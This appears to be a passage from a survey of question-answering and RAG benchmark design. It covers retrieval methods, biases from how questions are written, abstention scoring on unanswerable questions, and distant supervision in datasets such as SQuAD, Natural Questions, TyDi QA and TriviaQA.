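Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) made such a comparison for retrievers in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, testing two ways of searching Wikipedia on five datasets. The first was BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that, like DrQA's TF-IDF, gives rare words more weight.

The second, ORQA, learns to search. One BERT model turns the question q into a vector of 128 numbers, h(q), and another turns each of 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text into a vector h(b). The retrieval score is the inner product of the two, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

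S(b, q) = h(q) · h(b)

A block can score high without sharing any words with the question, but 128 numbers cannot record exactly which words it contains.

ORQA first trains its retriever on Wikipedia. The training program picks a random sentence, treats it as a question, and has the retriever find the text that surrounded it among thousands of candidates. In one example, the sentence compares the speed and stamina of some animals with those of horses, and the surrounding text is about zebras. The sentence doesn't mention zebras, so the retriever has to match the two by meaning. A softmax converts the retrieval scores of all the candidates into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the true surrounding text.

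The program normally deletes the sentence from its surroundings, but leaves it in place 10% of the time so that the retriever also learns to use shared words. When Lee and colleagues always left the sentence in place, the retriever only had to match words, and the system's final score on Natural Questions fell by 6 points, to almost exactly BM25's level. When they always deleted it, the score fell by nearly 10 points. So matching words helps with natural questions too, but it isn't enough on its own.

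After this practice, the system trained on each dataset's questions and answers. The table gives the exact match (EM) scores of BM25 and ORQA with the same kind of reader.

| Dataset | Source of questions | Writer knew the answer | Writer saw the evidence | Keyword search (BM25) | Learned search (ORQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google queries | No | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | No | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |
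| CuratedTrec | Queries to older search engines | No | No | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz websites | Yes | No | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Yes | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 |

Which method looks better depends on the dataset. Learned search loses 13 points on SQuAD but doubles the score on WebQuestions.

Keyword search also wins narrowly on TriviaQA, although its question writers did not see a passage. Lee and colleagues attribute this to hints that people put in a question when they already know the answer. One TriviaQA question asks what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood, and mentions that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Someone who only wanted to know the name of the house would have little reason to add that. Such details give keyword search more rare words to match.

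The 13-point gap on SQuAD is probably larger than the effect of wording alone. All of SQuAD's questions come from 536 articles, so ORQA was trained to search using questions about a few hundred subjects and then tested on questions about others. When the test questions were instead held out from the training data, and so covered the same subjects, BM25 led by only 1.6 points.

The *ReQA* experiment avoids this problem because its main learned retriever had trained on neither dataset. It had learned from more than a billion questions and answers on sites such as Reddit. The test was how often each method ranked the right paragraph first:

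| | SQuAD (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 51.7 | 6.6 |
| Learned search (USE-QA) | 53.3 | 24.7 |

Natural Questions was harder for both methods, partly because there were three times as many paragraphs to choose from. But the learned retriever's lead also grew, from about 2 points on SQuAD to 18. The learned retriever did better on both datasets here, whereas keyword search did better on SQuAD in Lee and colleagues' test. In both experiments, keyword search compared much more favourably on SQuAD than on questions from people who were looking for an answer.

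Lee and colleagues advised researchers to stop using SQuAD for systems that learn to search. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, tested ORQA's successor only on the three datasets whose question writers did not know the answer, and raised the score on Natural Questions to 40.4. Using only those datasets makes sense for a product that will answer strangers' questions, but it leaves out the questions on which keyword search does best. Some users ask such questions, for instance when they are trying to find a document they have read before.

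### Language models as question writers

Today a language model often writes the questions from a document it is given. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes machine-written queries as the standard way to test RAG systems, and notes that they tend to be wordy and grammatically complete, while real users' queries are short.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Filip J. (2026) found that writing questions from the passage can lead developers to choose the wrong retriever, much as SQuAD could in 2019. For a university faculty's information system, Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the documents, and students supplied another 322 in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. Tuning on the generated questions led to the choice of a retriever that combined keyword search with learned search. The keyword search helped with the long generated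 questions but not with the students' short ones, and the resulting system took up to eight times as long as the fastest configuration.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared RAG systems that retrieved different amounts of text and found that generated questions ranked them in much the same order as human-written ones. However, the top search result was usually enough to answer a generated question, while questions in most of the human-written sets often needed more. Generated questions may therefore be good enough for comparing similar systems but still make the search look too easy. One of the human-written sets was SQuAD, so not all the human-written questions came from people who wanted to know the answer.

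### Questions that need their paragraph

The other effect of writing from a passage makes an open-domain test harder. Clark and Gardner labelled 500 random SQuAD questions by how much of their context a reader would need to understand them:

- 67.4% were clear on their own.
- 22.6% were clear to someone who knew the title of the article. An example is "What individual is the school named after?", from the article on Harvard University.
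- 10% needed the paragraph itself, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?"

Ahmad and colleagues give the example "What instrument did he mostly compose for?", from the article on Chopin. They also found that "How tall is Mount Olympus?" occurs twice in SQuAD with different answers, because Greece and Cyprus each have a mountain with that name.

These questions cause no problems in the original test, but an open-domain system doesn't see the paragraph. It may name the founder of a different school, which would be a reasonable answer, but the scoring script will count it as wrong.

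Unclear questions can account for at most about 13 of the 42 points in DrQA's fall from 69.5 to 27.1 EM, assuming that the sample Clark and Gardner labelled resembles the questions in DrQA's test. They labelled 67.4% of the sample as clear. Even if DrQA got every unclear question wrong, it would have answered 27.1 / 67.4, or 40%, of the clear questions correctly, which is about 13 points above its overall score.

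An open-domain test made from SQuAD is therefore too easy in one respect and too hard in another. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because the words borrowed from the passage help some retrievers much more than others.

### Questions from people who wanted to know

The alternative is to collect questions from people who don't know the answer, and to look for the answers afterwards. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, did this with Google's search logs:

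1. They took queries of at least eight words that several users had entered within a short period. Simple rules picked out the ones likely to be questions, such as those with "who", "when" or "where" followed by a suitable verb.
2. They ran each query through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page was among the top five results.
3. An annotator looked at the question without the page and rejected it if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible, based on a false assumption or a request for an opinion.
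4. If the question was acceptable, the annotator looked through the whole page for a "long answer", usually a paragraph, that contained all the information needed. The annotator could also report that there was none.
5. Within the long answer, the annotator marked a short answer if there was one. This could be one or more names or phrases, or a simple yes or no.

The whole task took 80 seconds on average. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the questions, and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. The 51% without a long answer, including the questions rejected in step 3, stayed in the dataset with no answer marked. Five people independently annotated each development and test question. A system must answer if at least two of the five found an answer, and decline otherwise.

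TyDi QA covers eleven languages, from Arabic to Thai, and gets its questions from paid annotators:

1. An annotator read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that those characters did not answer and that the annotator genuinely wanted answered. The question could wander off the subject. A prompt about apples, for example, might lead to a question about the disease that killed Steve Jobs.
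2. A Google search, restricted to Wikipedia in the same language, supplied the top-ranked article.
3. An annotator selected the paragraph that best answered the question, or reported that no paragraph did.
4. If possible, the annotator also marked the shortest phrase that would do as an answer, or chose yes or no.

Annotators found no suitable paragraph for 24% of the Arabic questions, 50% of the English ones and 76% of the Kiswahili ones. When experts checked a sample in Finnish and Russian, they found an answer in the article in 15% of the cases where an annotator had found none.

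Clark and colleagues also tested whether training on SQuAD prepares a model for the questions in their dataset, TyDi QA. They supplied the right paragraph and removed the questions without an answer, so that the task differed from SQuAD mainly in the style of its questions. On the English questions, a model trained on SQuAD scored 73.4 F1 and the same model trained on TyDi QA scored 76.8. Training on SQuAD gave the lower score even though SQuAD has far more English questions than TyDi QA, so Clark and colleagues conclude that SQuAD's questions are of very limited value for training.

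A 3.4-point gap seems modest for such a strong conclusion. The average gap in the other languages was much larger (56.4 against 79.0), but the SQuAD-trained model was not trained on any questions in those languages. Question style seems to have less effect on a reader model that already has the right paragraph than on a retriever that has to find it.

### What the search tool leaves out

A person who writes a question from a passage already has the answer, but somebody has to find the answer to a natural question, and both datasets used Google for this. Ahmad and colleagues object that this favours answers that existing search methods can find. Their example is the question of which US county is the most densely populated. Wikipedia's article on New York City contains the answer, but a search engine is unlikely to return it because most of the article is about other things. SQuAD started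 from randomly chosen articles instead, so its answers can be in articles that a search would be unlikely to return.

As before, G means that Google's top five results include a Wikipedia page. A score on Natural Questions estimates P(correct | G), because step 2 removed every other question. Lee and colleagues narrowed the selection further in their open-domain version by keeping only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens. This left 87,925 of the 307,373 training questions, or 29%. For every question in that version, an annotator had found an answer on a page that Google had returned. The system no longer receives the page, but once again it doesn't need to detect unanswerable questions.

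Other choices also shape the questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues left out queries shorter than eight words because they wanted complex questions, although the students in Filip J.'s survey averaged only 6.8 words. TyDi QA's prompts influenced what people asked. In a sample of 100 questions, every one shared one or two words with its prompt.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the bias from search tools but call it moderate, and they consider the hints in SQuAD and TriviaQA "arguably more problematic". They also doubt that anyone could collect an unbiased dataset at a practical cost. Their results suggest that Google's involvement gave little advantage to plain keyword search, since BM25 lost clearly on Natural Questions. But Google's search engine does far more than match keywords, so it may have favoured learned search instead. The experiment can't rule this out, because the same search engine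 helped to select the questions and find the pages.

### More than one correct reading

People who don't know the answer often ask imprecise questions. Clark and colleagues mention "What is sugar made from?", which could be about sugar's chemical formula or the plants it comes from. A writer who can see the passage is less likely to notice that a question has a second reading, because the passage makes one reading obvious.

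People who understand a question in the same way may still mark different answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate a sample of their questions. For a question about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, the annotators gave eleven different correct answers. Fourteen people marked "to the lungs" or part of that phrase, six chose something more precise, and five decided that no short answer was adequate. Extra reference answers can deal with this variation, but they don't help when a question has two readings and the user wants only one.

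*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 173 such questions about company filings, in English and Chinese. One of them is "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" For 2023, the filing gives $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for Family of Apps, the division that includes Facebook and Instagram. Each question has a "default" reading, which a non-expert would supposedly assume, and an "intended" reading, which extra context specifies. The model does not see this context, but in some versions of the test it can ask the user yes-or-no questions.

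When GPT-4o could search the filings but not ask questions, 37.0% of its answers were correct under the default reading, and 12.1% of the same answers were correct under the intended one. A benchmark with a single reference answer would have reported only one of these scores, depending on which reading its annotators had written down. To see which reading annotators would choose, Wang and colleagues showed five people the questions and passages without the additional context. The five recorded the default reading 66% of the time and reported noticing another defensible answer less than 8% of the time.

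GPT-4o had little trouble with the filings themselves, since its accuracy under the intended reading rose to 93.1% when it received the additional context. When it could ask questions instead, its accuracy fell to 4.6%. GPT-5 improved from 6.4% to 20.2% when it could ask, but eleven of the sixteen models tested did no better or did worse. Newer models are better at finding the intended reading by search alone. On a smaller set of 50 questions, GPT-5.6 scored 36% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46%.

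The threefold difference between GPT-4o's two scores is not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary benchmarks overstate accuracy. Wang and colleagues discarded a question if a model reached the intended answer and reading in at least two of ten attempts without the additional context. This removed many questions whose intended reading is the natural one, which lowered scores under the intended reading. The labels are also debatable. Most people who ask about Meta's operating income probably mean the whole company, but the benchmark's default is the figure for Family of Apps.

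## Can a system tell when the answer is missing?

In the original SQuAD, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system never lost points by answering. In practice, a search may return the wrong page, and some questions have no answer anywhere. The system should then abstain, or decline to answer. A benchmark can test this only if it includes unanswerable questions. Its makers must decide how many to include and where to get them, and both decisions strongly affect the score.

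### Scoring an abstention

SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2018, has a simple rule. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks and any answer earns nothing, for both EM and F1. On an answerable question, the system gets its usual EM or F1, and abstaining earns nothing. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, the overall score is

score = (1 − u) × (score on answerable questions) + u × (share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains)

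The share of unanswerable questions, u, can decide which of two systems scores higher. Suppose system A never abstains and gets 80% of answerable questions right, while system B gets only 70% right but abstains on 80% of the unanswerable ones. A scores 0.8(1 − u) and B scores 0.7(1 − u) + 0.8u, so B scores higher when more than one question in nine is unanswerable.

| Share of unanswerable questions | System A | System B |
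|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 70 |
| 10% | 72 | 71 |
| 20% | 64 | 72 |
| 50% | 40 | 75 |

More generally, if the bolder system is d points better on answerable questions and the more cautious one correctly abstains e points more often, the cautious one scores higher overall when u is above d / (d + e). For a user, the relevant u is the share of questions that will reach the reader without a usable passage. In Financial Touchstone, the benchmark of annual reports, retrieval failed on 19.4% of questions. At that rate B would be the better choice, although a test like the original SQuAD would favour A.

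The share of unanswerable questions also affects how readily a system should abstain. Under SQuAD 2.0's scoring rule, a system does best by abstaining whenever the question is more likely to be unanswerable than its best answer is to be correct. Suppose half of all questions are unanswerable, and a system correctly estimates a 60% chance (odds of 3 to 2) that a particular one is. If only a tenth of all questions were unanswerable, the same evidence would give odds nine times lower, 1 to 6, or a chance of about 14%. A system tuned for the first situation would abstain far too often in the second. Rajpurkar and colleagues may have seen a mild version of this problem, since a third of their training questions are unanswerable but about half of their test questions are. Choosing each system's threshold for abstaining on the development questions worked slightly better than letting it pick its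 most probable option, and they suggest the different proportions as a possible reason.

Natural Questions uses a different scoring rule, which gives no direct credit for abstaining. The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of answerable questions that it answers correctly. A system that always abstains on SQuAD 2.0's test questions gets 48.9 under SQuAD 2.0's own rule but 0 under this one. If B answers every answerable question and gets 30% of them wrong, the Natural Questions rule also raises the value of u above which B overtakes A from 11% to 27%.

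### Questions written to look answerable

SQuAD 2.0 combines the original SQuAD questions with 53,775 unanswerable ones. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions for articles from the original dataset, with up to five per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. Otherwise a system could spot the new questions because they shared few words with the paragraph, or because the paragraph had no phrase of the right type. The workers also saw the original questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones.

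One paragraph lists conservation measures, including the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The unanswerable question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the plausible answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand and sorted them by what made them unanswerable:

- 21% replaced a name, number or date with another.
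- 20% used an antonym. The paragraph says that the extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread, and the question asks which extinction led to their decline.
- 15% asked about something incompatible with what the paragraph says.
- 9% added or removed a negation.
- 4% set a condition that nothing in the paragraph meets.
- 24% asked for other information that the paragraph doesn't give.
- 7% were answerable after all.

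The best system tested when SQuAD 2.0 was released was Clark and Gardner's no-answer reader with word representations from a pretrained language model. The same design had scored 85.8 F1 on the original SQuAD. After training on SQuAD 2.0, it scored 66.3 on that dataset, compared with 89.5 for humans.

The fall of almost 20 points is hard to interpret because the two scores are on different scales. Always abstaining would earn nothing on the original test and 48.9 on the new one. Without separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, we also can't tell where the system lost its points. If it had kept its 85.8 on the answerable questions, it must have abstained on only 46% of the unanswerable ones. If that score had dropped to 70, it must have abstained on 62%.

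The way the workers wrote the unanswerable questions clearly made them harder. The system scored 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0's development questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable questions automatically, in about the same proportion. The system scored 83.0 when they paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when a program swapped names, numbers and antonyms in existing questions. The plausible answers also worked as intended. For both systems and people, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions matched the plausible answers exactly.

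### What gave the questions away

Asai and Choi (2021) report in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* that by January 2021 several systems had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0, while the best systems for Natural Questions and TyDi QA still scored below people. They measured how well systems could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones on all three datasets, with and without the text. The table gives the percentage of questions each method classified correctly.

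| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the same label | 50.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| BERT, question only | 63.0 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| A reader with the text | 94.1 | 82.5 | 79.4 |

Asai and Choi were surprised that the questions alone gave so little away in SQuAD 2.0, and suggest that the workers had imitated answerable questions well. However, seeing the question is worth 12 to 14 points over blind guessing on all three datasets, so SQuAD 2.0 isn't unusual in this respect. It is unusual in how much the text helps, which is 31 points compared with 9 or 10 on the other two. (The readers differ, and the one for TyDi QA was only a simple baseline.)

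The more useful cue in SQuAD 2.0 seems to be a mismatch between the question and the paragraph. Asai and Choi cite a 2019 analysis by Yatskar, which found that the unanswerable questions mostly imitate a confused person. They contain invented names, contradict the facts or miss the topic. With only one short paragraph to check, a good reader can learn to look for the part of the question that doesn't fit. This is a reading skill that the original SQuAD didn't require, but it is much narrower than establishing that a long document has no answer.

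Natural Questions includes things people typed that nobody could answer, and a model can recognize some of them from the wording alone. Asai and Choi examined 50 questions that both the question-only model and the reader had classified correctly. About a third were too vague or weren't questions at all, and others contained phrases such as "which of the following" but gave no options.

High accuracy from the question alone can be only slightly better than always guessing the more common label. Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, collected questions about mobile apps from people who had not seen the apps' privacy policies. BERT predicted from the question alone whether the policy would answer it, and was right 81% of the time. Their baseline labelled every question unanswerable and was right 25% of the time. The other three-quarters of the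 questions were answerable, so labelling every question answerable would have been right 75% of the time, only six points below BERT.

### Naturally occurring unanswerable questions

Nobody writes a search query to be unanswerable, so such questions need another explanation. Asai and Choi sampled 450 questions from Natural Questions and 350 from the Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu parts of TyDi QA, choosing only questions that all the original annotators had agreed had no answer. They annotated the English questions themselves and recruited native speakers for the others. The annotators searched the web for an answer to each question and assigned the question to one of six categories. The TyDi QA column combines the five languages.

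| Reason for the missing answer | Example | Natural Questions (%) | TyDi QA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact is not on the page | When did season 2 of *This Is Us* come out on DVD? | 25 | 61 |
| Needs a long explanation that no paragraph gives | How do Bernese and Swiss mountain dogs differ? | 20 | 7 |
| Needs facts from several places | How many Indian states have an international border? | 6 | 15 |
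| Unclear, subjective or not a question | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 38 | 8 |
| False premise | Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008? | 3 | 2 |
| Annotators missed the answer | Who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*? | 8 | 7 |

The first three categories make up 51% of the Natural Questions sample and 83% of the TyDi QA sample. Most of these questions do have answers, but the search had returned the wrong page or the dataset's format required a single paragraph to contain the whole answer. Of the answers the annotators found for the missing facts in Natural Questions, about three-quarters were on websites outside Wikipedia. In TyDi QA, about half were in a different Wikipedia article.

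"Unanswerable" therefore means something different in these datasets. SQuAD 2.0's questions can also have answers elsewhere, but their writers started from the right paragraph and changed a detail. In a natural dataset, the question is often sound but paired with the wrong page. If a system gave the correct DVD date from another source, the benchmark would mark it wrong.

Some kinds of missing answer were much easier to detect than others. On Natural Questions, the reader wrongly treated 7% of the unclear questions as answerable, compared with 24% of the questions that needed a fact not on the page. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and given a page about a Billy Joel song called "My Life", the reader confidently answered "Billy Joel". The error rate was 49% for questions whose answer the annotators had missed, but some of the answers counted as errors were correct.

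Asai and Choi also measured how much a system's score would improve if it always abstained correctly. On Natural Questions, a system called ETC scored 75.8 F1 at choosing the paragraph with the answer. When the researchers specified which questions had answers, its score rose to 84.6. The combined judgement of 25 annotators scored 87.2, so the decision to abstain accounted for 8.8 of the 11.4 points between the system and the annotators. For short answers, the same information raised the score by 5.1 points, almost exactly as much as supplying the right paragraph did.

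A perfect score may not be possible, because people disagree about which questions have answers. Two annotators of Natural Questions agreed on this only 79% of the time.

### Empty passages

Some tests from 2026 make missing evidence very easy to notice. SemEval-2026 Task 8 was a competition on conversational RAG systems. One subtask supplied a conversation and a set of passages and asked for a reply to the last question. Of the 507 test questions, 97 were unanswerable. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026) report in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* that all 97 came with no passages.

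Their own system won the subtask. Seven language models each wrote a reply, and an eighth chose the one that the passages supported best. When there were no passages, the system ignored the replies and returned a fixed sentence saying it had no answer. This rule earned a perfect score on 19% of the test without any reading.

Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the shortcut doesn't explain most of their success, because their system also did best on the 285 answerable questions. But it led the best single model there by only 0.003 (0.785 to 0.782, out of 1). On the whole test it led by 0.035 (0.783 to 0.748), so much of that lead probably came from the questions that the fixed sentence answered.

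Without the rule, some models missed even this obvious sign. Qwen 2.5 32B declined to answer only 24% of the unanswerable questions, and a smaller model the team trained for RAG declined 54%. The problem is harder in ordinary use, because a retriever nearly always returns something. Bondarenko and colleagues recommend supplying irrelevant passages with unanswerable questions in future.

Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, generate test questions from a company's own documents. To test whether a system can tell when the answer is missing, they search the collection for passages similar to those that contain the answer and have a language model label which of them are relevant. They then supply only irrelevant passages, or at most one that gives part of the answer. They only have to check that the supplied passages lack the answer, which takes far less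 work than proving that the whole collection lacks it.

### Matched pairs

Irrelevant passages don't help if the questions alone reveal whether the answer is present. A stricter design uses each question twice, once with the evidence and once without. A classifier given only the question must make the same prediction both times, so it will be right exactly half the time.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, paired each of 2,391 questions with three sets of five documents. One set contains the answer, one doesn't, and one contains two conflicting answers. The researchers replaced the names in the documents with invented ones to stop models from answering from memory. A classifier based only on which words occurred in the question and documents correctly identified the type of set 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

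Most of the 16 language models tested also stayed near 33%, even when the prompt told them to refuse or report a conflict where appropriate. Many of the smaller models answered everything, while larger ones often refused even when the answer was there. Averaged over four prompts, Olmo 3.1 32B correctly refused 97% of the time when the documents had no answer, but it responded correctly to only 41% of the sets that had one. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with only unanswerable questions.

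Huq and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the numbers the language model computes internally while processing the prompt. For Olmo, it identified the right set 90% of the time. The model's internal state apparently contains information about whether the documents answer the question, even when its reply doesn't reflect it. The comparison with the prompted models favours the classifier, though, because only the classifier had been trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset.

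The same gap between what models can detect and what they do appears when documents contain images. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made questions about long documents unanswerable, for instance by hiding a page, distorting a table or asking about a year the document doesn't cover. They tested models with a standard prompt, which allowed abstaining but didn't press for it, and with one that warned of consequences for wrong answers.

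| Model | Answerable: correct, standard prompt (%) | Unanswerable: declined, standard prompt (%) | Answerable: correct, with warning (%) | Unanswerable: declined, with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3 | 17.0 | 64.6 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | 2.0 | 61.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 58.2 | 3.6 | 59.8 | 37.9 |

The warning lowered GPT-5's score by only 1.7 points on the answerable questions and raised it by 51.5 points on the unanswerable ones. By the formula above, it raises the overall score once about 3% of questions are unanswerable. On a benchmark without unanswerable questions, GPT-5 would score slightly higher with the standard prompt, even though with that prompt it gave an answer to 98% of the questions that had none.

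Madhusudhan and colleagues also added a second agent that checked each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". Combined with the warning, this checker raised Claude's abstention rate to 94.3% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions to 45.4%. Under SQuAD 2.0's scoring rule, Claude would score higher with the checker than with the warning alone only if more than 45% of questions were unanswerable. The share in this test was 45%, so the two versions would have tied.

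The way the questions were selected made the test somewhat easier for the models. Two language models screened the altered questions. The researchers dropped a question if both models could still answer it, and a person reviewed it if the two disagreed. The screening models came from the same families as the tested ones, so similar models had already identified many of these questions as unanswerable when asked to check. Madhusudhan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues that found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, and that larger models were hardly better at it than small ones.

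Newer models show the same tendency on puzzles, though the right response is less clear. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted one sentence from each of 53 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, in which the solver works out an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. They chose the sentence either at random or to remove a word needed for as many questions as possible. The prompt told the models to write "N/A" if the remaining sentences were not enough. Over 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, Gemini 3 Flash did so on two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21. Claude abstained about as often after random deletions as after targeted ones, so it doesn't seem to have been reacting to the loss of necessary information.

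But the models' answers were often still correct. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on an altered version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. It may have seen the puzzles during training, since they are published, or worked out the missing word from related forms. Majmudar and Filatova's criterion overlooks such clues because it treats a word as lost if that exact form occurs nowhere else. Marking a correct answer wrong because the text doesn't support it makes sense only if the test is meant to measure how well a model uses the text.

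### Leaving out the unanswerable questions

Even when a benchmark has unanswerable questions, researchers don't always include them in their main results. MMLongBench-Doc, the source of Madhusudhan and colleagues' documents, has 1,091 questions, 244 of them labelled unanswerable. *TAEC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a method of managing the pages that a system collects over several searches. The paper's main results cover only the 847 answerable questions, because the method isn't meant to help a system abstain. An appendix gives the results for all 1,091.

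The table shows five systems that all use Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last column follows from the other two.

| System | 847 answerable questions (%) | All 1,091 questions (%) | 244 unanswerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 40.1 | 36.8 | 25 |
| ReAct (repeated searches, keeps every page) | 42.4 | 33.3 | 2 |
| M3RAG (plans searches and checks answers) | 47.6 | 40.7 | 17 |
| Base agent (keeps a record of its searches) | 44.5 | 45.7 | 50 |
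| TAEC (base agent plus the new method) | 50.1 | 46.9 | 36 |

With Gemini, TAEC's lead over the base agent shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.2 when unanswerable questions are included. With the other three language models in the study, it shrinks from 1.9–4.3 points to 0.6–1.7. Wu and colleagues say this is because their method isn't designed to encourage abstention, but with Gemini it actually reduced correct abstentions, from 50% to 36%. If about 28% of the benchmark's questions had been unanswerable instead of 22%, the base agent would have come first with Gemini.

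Other rankings do reverse. ReAct beats a single search on the answerable questions but loses to it on the full set, because ReAct almost never declines to answer. M3RAG beats the base agent on the answerable questions but finishes five points behind it on the full set.

In the same figures, language models given the same five pages from a single search differed widely in how often they declined unanswerable questions. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, correctly declined about 46% of them. Kimi K3 declined 34%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 25% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 9%, although all three were more than twice as accurate as GPT-4o mini on the answerable questions. The benchmark's makers labelled a question unanswerable if its own document lacked the answer, but Wu and colleagues let the systems search 36,233 pages from several benchmarks, so a few of the missing answers may have been on other pages.

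## Does a passage that contains the answer's words support the answer?

Testing a system on missing answers requires first deciding which passages contain the answer. Checking every passage by hand takes too long for a large dataset, so dataset makers often use distant supervision, in which a program searches each passage for the words of the reference answer and treats any match as evidence. Clark and Gardner show the weakness of this method with a question about which British general died at Khartoum in 1885.

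The answer is "Gordon", and the example passage contains the name four times. It mentions Gordon's return to Sudan, his death when rebels broke into the city, his nickname "Gordon of Khartoum", and a suggestion that he had defied orders. Only the sentence about his death answers the question, but distant supervision labels all four occurrences as correct.

A reader trained on such labels may learn to pick the wrong occurrence. Clark and Gardner reduced the problem by changing the training loss. If k runs over the tokens that start an occurrence of the answer, and i over all the tokens in the passage, the loss for the start of the answer is

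−log [ Σₖ exp(s(k)) / Σᵢ exp(s(i)) ]

This loss is the negative logarithm of the occurrences' total probability. Suppose the reader gives the "Gordon" in the sentence about his death a probability of 0.40, and the other three 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The total is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to each occurrence's score is proportional to that occurrence's probability, so training pushes up the score of the 0.40 occurrence eight times as hard as that of the 0.05 one. Training can therefore concentrate the probability on one occurrence, although nothing guarantees that it is the right one.

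On TriviaQA's web pages, an otherwise unchanged reader scored 50.2 exact match when trained on a randomly chosen occurrence and 56.2 when trained with this loss. *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (2019) describes a stricter method that trains the reader only on the occurrence to which it currently assigns the highest probability.

The benchmark score doesn't show which occurrence of the answer's words a reader copied. EM and F1 compare only words, so a reader that copies "Gordon" from the nickname gets a full score.

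### How TriviaQA pairs questions with documents

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) relied on distant supervision to build *TriviaQA* in four steps:

1. They collected questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and dropped questions of fewer than four tokens.
2. They submitted each question, without its answer, to the search engine Bing. They removed trivia sites from the results and downloaded the top ten remaining pages.
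3. They added the Wikipedia articles about people, places and things named in the question.
4. They discarded every document that did not contain the answer's words.

The result was 95,956 questions, down from 110,495 before the last step, and about 663,000 documents with an average length of 2,895 words.

The last step guarantees only that the answer's words appear in the document, so TriviaQA has a weaker form of SQuAD's answer-presence guarantee. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which the words aren't enough to support the answer. The question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A page that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film passes the filter even if it never mentions the campaign.

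To find out how often this happens, Joshi and colleagues asked one person to answer 1,345 questions from the web documents and 986 from Wikipedia, and to abstain if the documents lacked the necessary facts. They report that the evidence was sufficient for 75.4% of the web questions and 79.7% of the Wikipedia ones. The question-document pairs that the annotator answered correctly became a separate "verified" test set.

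These estimates are rough. The verified set contains 881 Wikipedia questions, which would be 89% of 986, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The standard was also fairly lenient. One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah and founded Salt Lake City. The annotator could answer "Brigham Young" from a document that mentioned only the city's founding.

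### The highest score that reading can earn

If about a quarter of the web documents don't support the answer, a system that reads perfectly and never guesses can score only about 75%. Clark and Gardner's best reader scored 66.4 EM and 71.3 F1 on the web test set, and they concluded that it was approaching the upper bound. But it scored only 80.0 EM on the verified questions, where a perfect reader could have scored close to 100.

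The two EM scores also give an estimate of how often the reader was right without evidence. Let S now mean that the document really supports the answer. If the verified questions are typical of all the supported ones, then

66.4 = 0.754 × 80.0 + 0.246 × P(correct | not S)

which makes P(correct | not S) about 25%. The filter makes guessing easier, because the right string is always somewhere in the document. A perfect reader that guessed equally well would score about 81 instead of 75.

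Joshi and colleagues also use the 75.4% figure as human accuracy, even though they told their annotator to abstain when the evidence was missing. A system that always answers could therefore beat the human score without reading better than the annotator.

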